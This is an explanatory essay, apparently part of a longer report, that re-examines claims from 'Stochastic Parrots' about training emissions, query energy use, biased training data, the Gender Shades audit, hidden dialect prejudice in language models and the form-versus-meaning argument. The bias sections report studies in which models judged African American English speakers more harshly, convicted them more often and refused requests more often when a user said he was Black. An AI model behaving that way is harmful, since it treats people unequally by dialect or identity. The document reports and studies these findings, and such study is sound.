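Strubell and colleagues mistakenly assumed that Google's researchers had tested designs on the full-sized task. To save money, the researchers had used a smaller version of the Transformer, which cut the computation per training step by a factor of about 2.33, and had given it an eighth as much text per step. These two differences together account for the factor of 18.7.

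The total in each column below is the number of steps multiplied by the number of chips used for each step, the hours per step, and the emissions per chip-hour.

| | Estimate by Strubell and colleagues | Same chips, smaller task | Google's actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 979 million | 979 million | 979 million |
| Chips per step | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per step | 0.00028 | 0.00012 | 0.0000333 |
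| Chip-hours | 2,192,960 | 117,480 | about 32,600 |
| CO2 per chip-hour | 0.1295 kg | 0.1295 kg | 0.0986 kg |
| Total | 284 tonnes | 15.2 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The drop from 15.2 to 3.2 tonnes comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre, so it does not correct an error in the same sense. Strubell and colleagues had estimated the emissions from running the search on graphics chips in an average American data centre. Google ran it on its own chips, which did about 3.3 times as much work for the same electricity, in a building with an energy overhead of 10 percent instead of 58. The estimate was 88 times Google's actual emissions, but 18.7 is a fairer measure of the mistake.

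The 2019 paper's two cost estimates for the search differed enough to suggest an error. It put the cost at $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's chips and $943,000 to $3.2 million on graphics chips. The first calculation correctly used the small model's training time, but the second used the large model's. Bender and colleagues repeated the $150,000 cost from the first and the 284 tonnes from the second, apparently without noticing that the two were inconsistent.

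Patterson and colleagues were generous about the error, crediting the 2019 team with "considerable effort" and admitting that the necessary details were scattered across several parts of Google's own paper. They were more critical of how other people had used the number. Developers don't search for a new design every time they train a model, and this search had found one that reached the same accuracy with about 25 percent less energy. Using that design to train a single chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced. This counts against citing the search as an example of the emissions from training a model, as "Stochastic Parrots" did.

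### Strubell's side

Six years later, Strubell co-authored *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025). *Misinformation by Omission* explains that the 2019 paper was for specialists, who would have understood that architecture search is unusual. Then one of its authors tweeted a table containing the comparison with cars, and journalists applied it to AI training in general. The 2019 paper had also included a model whose training produced only 26 pounds of emissions. This explains how the figure came to be misapplied, but the calculation behind it was still wrong.

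The emissions from training later language models give Luccioni and colleagues a better defence. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, about 40 times the disputed estimate. Patterson and colleagues had themselves estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3, but only 4 to 96 tonnes for each of the four large Google models they examined.

The 284-tonne figure was therefore wrong for the search, too high for most large models of the time, and too low for the most famous one. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about ever larger models, and 284 tonnes was a better rough guide to their emissions than the corrected 3.2, though partly by luck. The paper's conclusion held because it depended more on the growth of models than on this one example.

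The mistake still did harm. In a sample of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, Luccioni and colleagues found 9 that repeated the claim about five cars. More than half used another doubtful figure, that a ChatGPT request takes 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. That figure came from a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, and a 2009 statement about searches. Luccioni and colleagues think overestimates like these damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to publish real data. They are equally critical of the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by up to 10 percent, which they trace to consultants' reports that never set out the calculation.

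### Who bears the cost

The environmental argument was also about who is harmed and who benefits. Besides the Maldives, Bender and colleagues gave the example of Sudan, where floods had affected more than 800,000 people and nobody was building comparable models for Sudanese Arabic. They wrote that the people who benefited were those who could afford a smart speaker and spoke a language variety it could handle.

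Patterson and colleagues accepted that the 2021 paper raised "several legitimate issues" but offered Google's translation model GShard as a counterexample to the claim that large models serve only people who are already well served. Google had trained GShard on 100 languages, and translation improved most for those with the least text available, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted 4.3 tonnes. The example is a good answer to that claim, but it doesn't address the complaint about huge models built mainly for English.

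The link from any one model to a flood is also very weak. Data centres of all kinds cause less than 1 percent of the world's CO2 emissions, according to the research group Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Unequal burdens are easier to demonstrate near the data centres themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power a data centre in Memphis. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in early 2026 data centres may have accounted for up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

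### From training to use

Bender and colleagues wrote that the cost of running models might come to "greatly outweigh" the cost of training them. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by the chipmaker Nvidia and by Amazon that running models already made up 80 to 90 percent of the computing for machine learning. If training takes 10 percent of a model's energy and use takes 90 percent, a design that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy of use by a fifth lowers the total by 8 percent. A developer who compared only training energy could therefore choose the model that uses more energy overall.

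The division into training and use also leaves out experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times more computing on these than on the final training run. Strubell and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale in 2019, when they added up the computing behind one of their own language systems. Training the finished model took 120 hours of chip time, while the whole project took 4,789 training jobs and nearly 240,000 hours.

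In 2025 companies began publishing figures for individual queries. Google published its figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the French developer Mistral AI published its own in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Microsoft researchers instead simulated large models running in busy data centres, in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025).

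| Source | Figure for one query | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g CO2, 0.26 mL water | Median text prompt to Gemini; includes cooling and idle machines, but not training, outside networks or users' devices |
| Mistral AI | 1.14 g CO2, 45 mL water | A 400-token response (roughly 300 words); includes the manufacture of servers |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh, or 3.91 Wh for long reasoning | Median for models above 200 billion parameters; running the model only |
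| Ostrovsky | about 0.6 Wh | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of the energy for developing the model |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain what that figure included. All these energy figures except the one for long reasoning are far below the old estimate of 3 watt-hours.

The disclosures from Mistral and Google differ in their boundaries, workloads and units, as Mytton warns in *Energy use of AI inference*, so they don't show that a query to Mistral emits 38 times as much carbon as one to Google. For example, Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys, while Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid. The subtraction lowers Google's emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the emissions from the electricity for a median prompt from about 0.08 grams to 0.02.

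Google also chose to report a median rather than an average, because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. Elsworth and colleagues rank Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt and report the figure for whichever model answers the middle prompt. This is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but the median would stay the same even if those demanding prompts used ten times as much electricity.

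### From one query to a year

At the median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, a service that answers a billion queries a day would use 310 megawatt-hours a day, or about 113 gigawatt-hours a year. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 700 megawatt-hours a day for the same number of queries, or about 256 gigawatt-hours a year. Their total is more than twice as high because longer answers pull the average above the median, and because they add 31 percent for networking, spare machines and uneven demand. If a tenth of the queries need long reasoning, the total rises to about 620 gigawatt-hours a year. They think foreseeable efficiency measures could reduce that to roughly 290.

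A service's total energy use can rise while its energy per query falls. A company that cuts the energy per query to a tenth but answers twenty times as many queries uses twice as much electricity. Google cut the energy of its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Meanwhile, people have been moving to more demanding uses. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison passed on a heavy user's estimate that a day's work with an AI coding agent equals about 4,400 ordinary queries. At 0.31 watt-hours each, that is about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, similar to running a dishwasher once.

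Google's accounts show the same pattern. Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer, reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its electricity use grew 37 percent in 2025. S&P Global (2026) puts its data centres' consumption at 42 terawatt-hours, more than double the 2022 figure. Brandt emphasises that emissions from Google's own operations fell 2 percent because it had bought so much clean energy. But emissions from its suppliers rose 25 percent. *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's total emissions rose 18 percent, the largest yearly increase it has reported, and that its water use rose 34 percent.

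Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50 percent. The agency expects data centres' total consumption to roughly double by 2030, even though the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Data centres used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the global total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Language models' share is unknown, because the data-centre figure also includes video streaming, email and everything else that runs on servers.

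Google's researchers had expected emissions from training to fall. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" of data-centre energy use had not happened, citing a study in which consumption had grown only 6 percent since 2010 while computing capacity grew 550 percent. The next year, several of them went further in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), calculating that best practice could cut the emissions from training a model 65-fold within two years. Companies don't publish their total emissions from training, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. But Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, because developers have used efficiency gains to build bigger models. Dean, who had complained that "Stochastic Parrots" neglected research on efficiency, co-wrote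 the 2021 paper. The research he wanted included was relevant but a poor guide to total consumption.

### What publishing the estimates changed

The best-documented effect of the 2019 estimate is the correction it prompted. Only Google knew how it had run the search, and Patterson and colleagues published the details while showing that outsiders had got it wrong. They also measured four other Google models and obtained data on GPT-3 from OpenAI. They thanked Strubell for suggesting that they include the five large models, and endorsed her team's calls for researchers to report training time and for conferences to reward efficiency as well as accuracy.

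The correction of the mistaken estimate also had effects. Some Google employees who read early drafts of it moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with lower emissions. This reduced harm, although nobody says by how much. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper on architecture search, reports that its search emitted 2.06 tonnes, "following the recommendations of Patterson et al.", the paper that made the correction.

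There is weaker evidence that "Stochastic Parrots" led to these changes. It brought the 2019 estimate to a much larger audience and added the argument about who bears the environmental harm, but it appeared after the first tools for estimating a model's emissions and cites some of them. Patterson and colleagues mention it in connection with fairness and bias, and they credit earlier papers with raising awareness of emissions. It is less clear whether the 2019 study prompted those early tools, since the fact that they appeared soon afterwards is not enough to show that it did. The study's link to AI Energy Score, which rates how much energy models use, is firmer, because Luccioni and colleagues report that the rating system adapted a method devised by Strubell, Luccioni and a colleague.

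Developers disclosed more about their models' environmental impact for a while, then disclosed less. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released since 2010. No developer directly reported energy use or emissions before 2019. The share that did peaked at 10 percent in 2022, then fell sharply as language models became commercial products. In May 2025, on a service that offers access to many models, 84 percent of the text processed went through models whose developers had published no information that could be used to estimate the models' environmental impact. Appeals to researchers' sense of duty seem to have persuaded researchers, but to have had only a brief effect on companies facing competition.

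The disclosures of 2025 were partly a response to outside criticism. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that data from the largest companies was missing "when it is needed most", citing Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell. They separately attribute the tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks to disagreement about what to measure. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's study, acknowledges the criticism more directly in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025). It says that AI's footprint escapes proper scrutiny, "as pointed out by many researchers in the field", and that the study was meant to help fix this. The statement is evidence that researchers as a group had influence, but not that any particular paper did.

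The EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document their "known or estimated energy consumption". MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported that the European Commission opened a consultation in April 2026 on how to measure this. The results may also support an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The requirement resembles what Strubell and colleagues asked for in 2019 and what "Stochastic Parrots" repeated two years later. The resemblance and timing don't show that either paper influenced the Act, which would take a drafting document or an amendment that relied on one of them.

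The law also requires little. It sets no limit on energy use, and developers must keep documentation but need not publish it. A developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Strubell and colleagues made a mistaken estimate of this kind, but a developer working from its own records would at least know the size of the model it had trained.

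## Social bias: what audits changed and what fixes missed

Dean's complaint that "Stochastic Parrots" neglected work on mitigation was strongest on bias. How much this matters depends on whether exposing a harm can reduce it even if the researcher offers no fix. In the best-documented case, companies improved their face-analysis software within months of a critical test. Developers of language models trained them against open racism but left a less visible kind in place.

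### How web text leaves people out

Bender and colleagues argued that even a very large collection of web text is a poor sample of what people think. Internet users are disproportionately young and from richer countries, and the people who contribute to the sites that supply much of the text are even less representative. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8 and 15 percent were women or girls.

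Harassment then drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite research on cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. People who leave may write elsewhere, but crawlers, which collect web pages by following links, are less likely to find sites with few links. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

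Finally, developers filter the crawled pages. OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to, and nobody measured what else it removed. For the training data behind Google's Switch-C, engineers discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. This filter probably removes a good deal of pornography, but it also removes pages on which LGBTQ people use words such as "twink" about themselves, so a technical fix causes some of the harm that the paper describes.

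Later research supports the point about filters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a study in which automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately removed African American English. The dialect made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. The evidence about who writes online is less conclusive, because it reveals little about what they write. Bender and colleagues asserted that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population, and a survey of Reddit users' sex and age can't establish that. They had somewhat better evidence in a study that found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data.

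A model also reflects the period when its developers collected its training text. Bender and colleagues use "value-lock" for the risk that software built on such a model will keep repeating older, less inclusive ideas after people have moved on. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors wrote and revised articles about earlier police shootings and connected them with new ones. A model trained before then would have learned only the older accounts. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up, but companies have replaced their models quickly, so cost was less of an obstacle than expected. Newer text doesn't help much, though, with movements that journalists ignore or cover only when there is violence.

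The "documentation debt" that the paper warned about had already hindered research by 2021. GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences in reply to harmless prompts, but OpenAI had not released the model's training data, so researchers looking for the cause examined GPT-2's instead.

Bender and colleagues called tests that expose bias "extremely valuable" but warned that they cannot find every harm. Many tests use another program to score the model's text, and that program may be biased too. One such scorer, Perspective API, gave sentences higher toxicity scores when they mentioned marginalised groups or particular names. Testers also must choose in advance which groups to check. Most testers started from categories in American law, such as race and gender, and would have missed prejudice against groups they had not thought to check.

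### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had already helped to show what an audit, a structured outside test of a system for a specified harm, could achieve without a fix. It tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Buolamwini and Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, sorted by sex and skin type with a dermatologist's help.

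The programs were right 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, which a company could easily have presented as good enough for everybody. But Microsoft's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. The pattern was much the same among South African politicians alone, so differences in photo quality between countries didn't explain it.

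Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February, much as security researchers do with software flaws. They did not build a better classifier. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each program mislabelled.

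| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell, while the rate for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly.

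The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive, but it can't prove that the audit caused the improvement. Neither company was tested in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random, adding Amazon because police were using its technology and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. With only five companies, ordinary differences in engineering could also account for part of the gap.

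The companies' own announcements are more direct evidence that the audit prompted the updates, because IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released them. The announcements also needed checking, since IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned more than 99 percent confidence.

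The repair was also narrow. A 2019 US government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. To make its data more varied, IBM also collected Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset.

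Critics who wanted facial recognition to be used less, rather than made more accurate, got some of what they wanted in June 2020. IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police for the time being. Campaigners had been citing the audit for two years, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial equality, which were probably the more immediate reason.

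Gender Shades is still a good counterexample to the claim that a researcher must supply the fix. The companies had engineers who could repair the fault once they knew about it, as in the first row of the invented hiring example. The audit also gave the companies a score they could improve and outsiders could check.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

An important later study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), found a prejudice in language models that the usual tests had missed. The researchers adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. Without mentioning race, they gave models a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same text in standard American English.

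The model then had to continue a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". As an invented example, suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the African American English version and 1 percent after the standard one. The model must associate the word with the dialect, because only the dialect has changed. Hofmann and colleagues repeated this with 2,019 pairs of tweets and several wordings of the prompt, on 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also used unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, and the overall results were consistent.

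Several models associated African American English most strongly with words that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same three words for African Americans in a 1933 study of stereotypes. On average, the models' associations were more negative than any that experimenters have recorded in people.

The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1 percent when it was standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These results show that dialect alone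 can change a model's decision, but no court tries anyone this way, so we can't use them to estimate how many real people such models would harm. Further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply penalising all nonstandard text.

Developers had been training models to avoid racist answers, partly by having people rate the models' responses. To test the effect of this training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on such ratings. They scored the adjectives each model preferred on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the models were asked directly about African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when they were given texts in African American English, a change small enough to be chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller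 ones, but more prejudice about dialect.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways other than human feedback, so comparing them is an imperfect test of its effect. The study's abstract correctly says that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap widened because the open answers improved, while the hidden stereotypes did not become significantly worse.

Hofmann and colleagues think developers missed the problem because people recognise open racism more easily. Developers filter it out of the data, train against it and test for it. But the common sets of human ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Bender and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021, warning that testers can miss a harm if they don't know what to look for.

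### Newer tests of bias

The prejudice was still there in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that had the same content in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, and the average share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower for that version. The gap was about 31 points for whether the writer was hireable and 18 points for whether the writer was intelligent, although three models showed no such bias on intelligence.

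One objection to the test is that it used just 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by applying a list of dialect features. Real writing may contain fewer such features and provoke a smaller reaction. A weaker objection is that "professional" is a matter of convention, and a model may only be predicting how an employer would react. That explains judgments of intelligence much less well.

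Törnberg also tested names, which reversed the hiring result. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names in otherwise identical texts, by 3 points on average. Studies of human employers have found the opposite. Yet 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias easiest to check, since anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" in a job application and compare the results. An auditor who checked only hiring judgements would have concluded that the models were fair or slightly favoured minorities.

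*Aligned but Blind* (2025) concludes that alignment training itself increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. It compared direct questions about racial stereotypes with indirect ones, using 9,232 prompts matched for length, word order and phrasing. Presumably a model that doesn't recognize that "black" may refer to people won't apply what it has learned about racism. The fixes also haven't worked against open racism in every model. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used Hofmann and colleagues' method on other models and found that all of them had negative associations with African Americans even when race was explicit.

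Stereotypes can also persist in flattering language. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), some older models produced stereotyped accounts of African Americans' upbringing in an extremely positive tone, so a program that scores text for negative sentiment would not have flagged them.

Safety training may also create new inequalities. Haq and Saldías gave two small open models the same tasks with different introductions. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the request was in African American English and didn't mention race, they almost never refused, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. The researchers think the training taught the models to react to explicit mentions of identity. But their dialect prompt was a single artificial sentence beginning "Yo", so the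 models may have been responding to its informality as much as to its dialect.

Attempts to reduce the hidden bias have had mixed results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias generally grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, though some other versions of one of the models didn't show this consistently. The team then retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Testing only separate ratings would therefore have overstated how well the fix worked.

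Letting models reason step by step before they answer has had more encouraging results. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning cut the average implicit bias score of GPT models from 0.413 to 0.130, and Claude models improved by even more. Gemini and Llama models did not improve significantly, and reasoning made almost no difference to stereotypes about skin tone. It may not reduce dialect bias much either, since GPT-5 can reason this way and still penalised African American English in Törnberg's test.

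### Why one harm shrank and the other persisted

Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* and named the models they tested. About a year and a half later, Törnberg found a dialect penalty in every model tested. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the bias may have shrunk in the meantime, but exposing it was not enough to eliminate it.

Gender Shades gave competing companies a simple error rate for the same kind of product, which they could reduce with more varied photographs. Dialect prejudice is harder to fix because it appears in many kinds of judgement. Törnberg also found it in models from all nine organisations, so customers can't easily put pressure on one company by switching to another. People who think researchers should supply fixes can reasonably cite dialect prejudice, because a harm that is hard to repair may persist until somebody works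 out how to repair it.

Developers with large budgets had been working on racial bias for years, and the improvement in their models' open answers made the remaining dialect prejudice easier to overlook. Somebody had to find it before they could start to fix it. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers surveyed in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) mention race, so the safety field was unlikely to find it.

Each side can therefore fairly criticize the other's work. Developers who fix only the bias that is easy to see may convince themselves and their customers that the problem is gone. Researchers who publish a diagnosis still rely on someone else to act, and whether anyone does depends largely on how easily the public can compare companies and how much the fix would cost them.

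### Documentation in practice

Some of the documentation work that "Stochastic Parrots" recommended in 2021 had already begun. In 2018 Gebru and several colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and discouraged uses. The following year Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. "Gender Shades" had called for the same kind of reporting, after Buolamwini and Gebru found that none of the three companies reported results on existing gender classification tests in their documentation.

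Model cards became common. OpenAI acknowledged in its card for GPT-3 that internet text overrepresents younger people and developed countries, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites the card for this reason. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, encourages developers to include a card with each model, and the largest companies publish long reports of this kind with their major releases. These reports usually cover tests of the finished model in much more detail than its training data. According to Meta's card for Llama 3, for example, the model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from publicly available sources. That is about 50 times as much text as GPT-3 processed in training. Leading developers now write documentation, but they have not adopted the rule in "Stochastic Parrots" that they should collect only as much data as they can document.

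The EU AI Act made part of this compulsory. Since August 2025, developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on the market, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main types of data, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text (generally the top 10 percent, with a shorter list for small companies). The Act gives copyright holders as an example of the people this should help, so the requirement is weak evidence that "Stochastic Parrots" influenced the law. Researchers could use a summary to see whether a particular website was a major source. But developers don't have to report whose writing their filters removed, so a summary would not show how much African American English or LGBTQ writing was lost.

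## Misleading fluency: whether the warning fits current models

A warning can be right even if the theory behind it is wrong. Nineteenth-century doctors blamed malaria on bad air from swamps, and people who followed their advice to avoid swamps caught less malaria because they also avoided the mosquitoes. The third criticism that Bender and colleagues made in 2021 may be similar. Their account of how language models work has held up poorly, and some people therefore dismiss their warning about how people read the models' output.

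Bender and colleagues made two claims that readers tend to conflate. The first is that language models string words together "without any reference to meaning". The second is that people tend to take fluent text as meaningful and assume that somebody vouches for it. Bender and colleagues used the first claim to support the second, reasoning that if a model means nothing by its output, any meaning a reader finds there is an illusion. But the second claim can be true even if the first is false. A swindler understands what he says and still misleads people, so evidence that models understand meaning would not show that people are good at judging what models write.

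### The argument from form and meaning

The first claim comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. The argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, and the paper won an award at a leading conference in the field.

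Bender and Koller call the observable part of language its form, which includes marks on a page and movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what someone uses the expression to get across. If *e* is "Open the window!", then *i* is roughly that the listener should open a particular window. Understanding someone means working out *i* from *e*. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window or a bank account. Text contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone has nothing to learn the pairing from.

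They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that after similarly worded messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it never learned what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller typed A's plea into a public demo of GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

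For a second example, suppose a model trains on all the correct Java code on GitHub but not on any examples of a program running. Bender and Koller say it would be absurd to ask this model to execute a program, because the code alone doesn't include the information needed to run it.

The argument combines a definition of meaning with a prediction that systems trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. However, Bender and Koller grant that a model could learn some meaning if its training data linked text to something else, such as photographs or signs that a conversation had succeeded. The code on GitHub, for example, contains unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. They concede that a learner equipped to recognise these tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

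### Objections from newer models

The simplest objection is that developers no longer train leading models on text alone. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the major models since GPT-4 have learned from images as well as text. Developers also train them with feedback from people and from software that checks their code and proofs. By Bender and Koller's own standard, such a model has access to at least some meaning.

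Gyges says this leaves defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrot" with a dilemma. If the phrase covers only systems trained to predict text, as the 2021 paper's definition implies, it no longer describes the leading models. If it also covers the newer systems, the argument from form doesn't support applying it to them.

Another objection comes from research on what happens inside models. Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images come to organise information in similar ways, and more so as they grow. Roughly, if a text model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "lorry", an image model tends to do the same with photographs. This would be hard to explain if the text model had learned only surface patterns. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.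 They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They agreed that networks capture which words are similar, but called similarity only a weak reflection of meaning. The Othello result is also less general than it looks, because the moves in a game completely determine the board, whereas the telegrams in the octopus story never completely determine the things they describe. Still, the study shows that a system can recover facts about a situation from records that never describe it directly, which the octopus story makes seem hopeless.

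The prediction about tests has been the least accurate. Gyges describes an experiment with an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained only on text. Researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, to spread the weight, and resting the laptop on top. This is much closer to the reasoning needed to build a weapon out of sticks than anything GPT-2 could produce.

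By late 2026, models had solved major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced two results on the gaps between prime numbers when it released GPT-6 Astra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

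Bender and colleagues wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". In the octopus story, A alone makes sense of the replies. The Lean version matters because Lean's check doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, however well the proof reads. The coherence of a proof that passes must therefore be in the proof itself, and a system that reliably produces such proofs is not "haphazardly stitching together" phrases.

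### What remains of the first claim

Bender has defended the argument with another thought experiment in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital (Bender, 2023). She asks whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time, if someone had removed every document that contains pictures or any language but Thai. You might notice that some short sequences recur and guess that they are grammatical words, or you might find an obvious translation of a book you know well. Bender says that only strategies like the second work, because they bring in information from outside the library.

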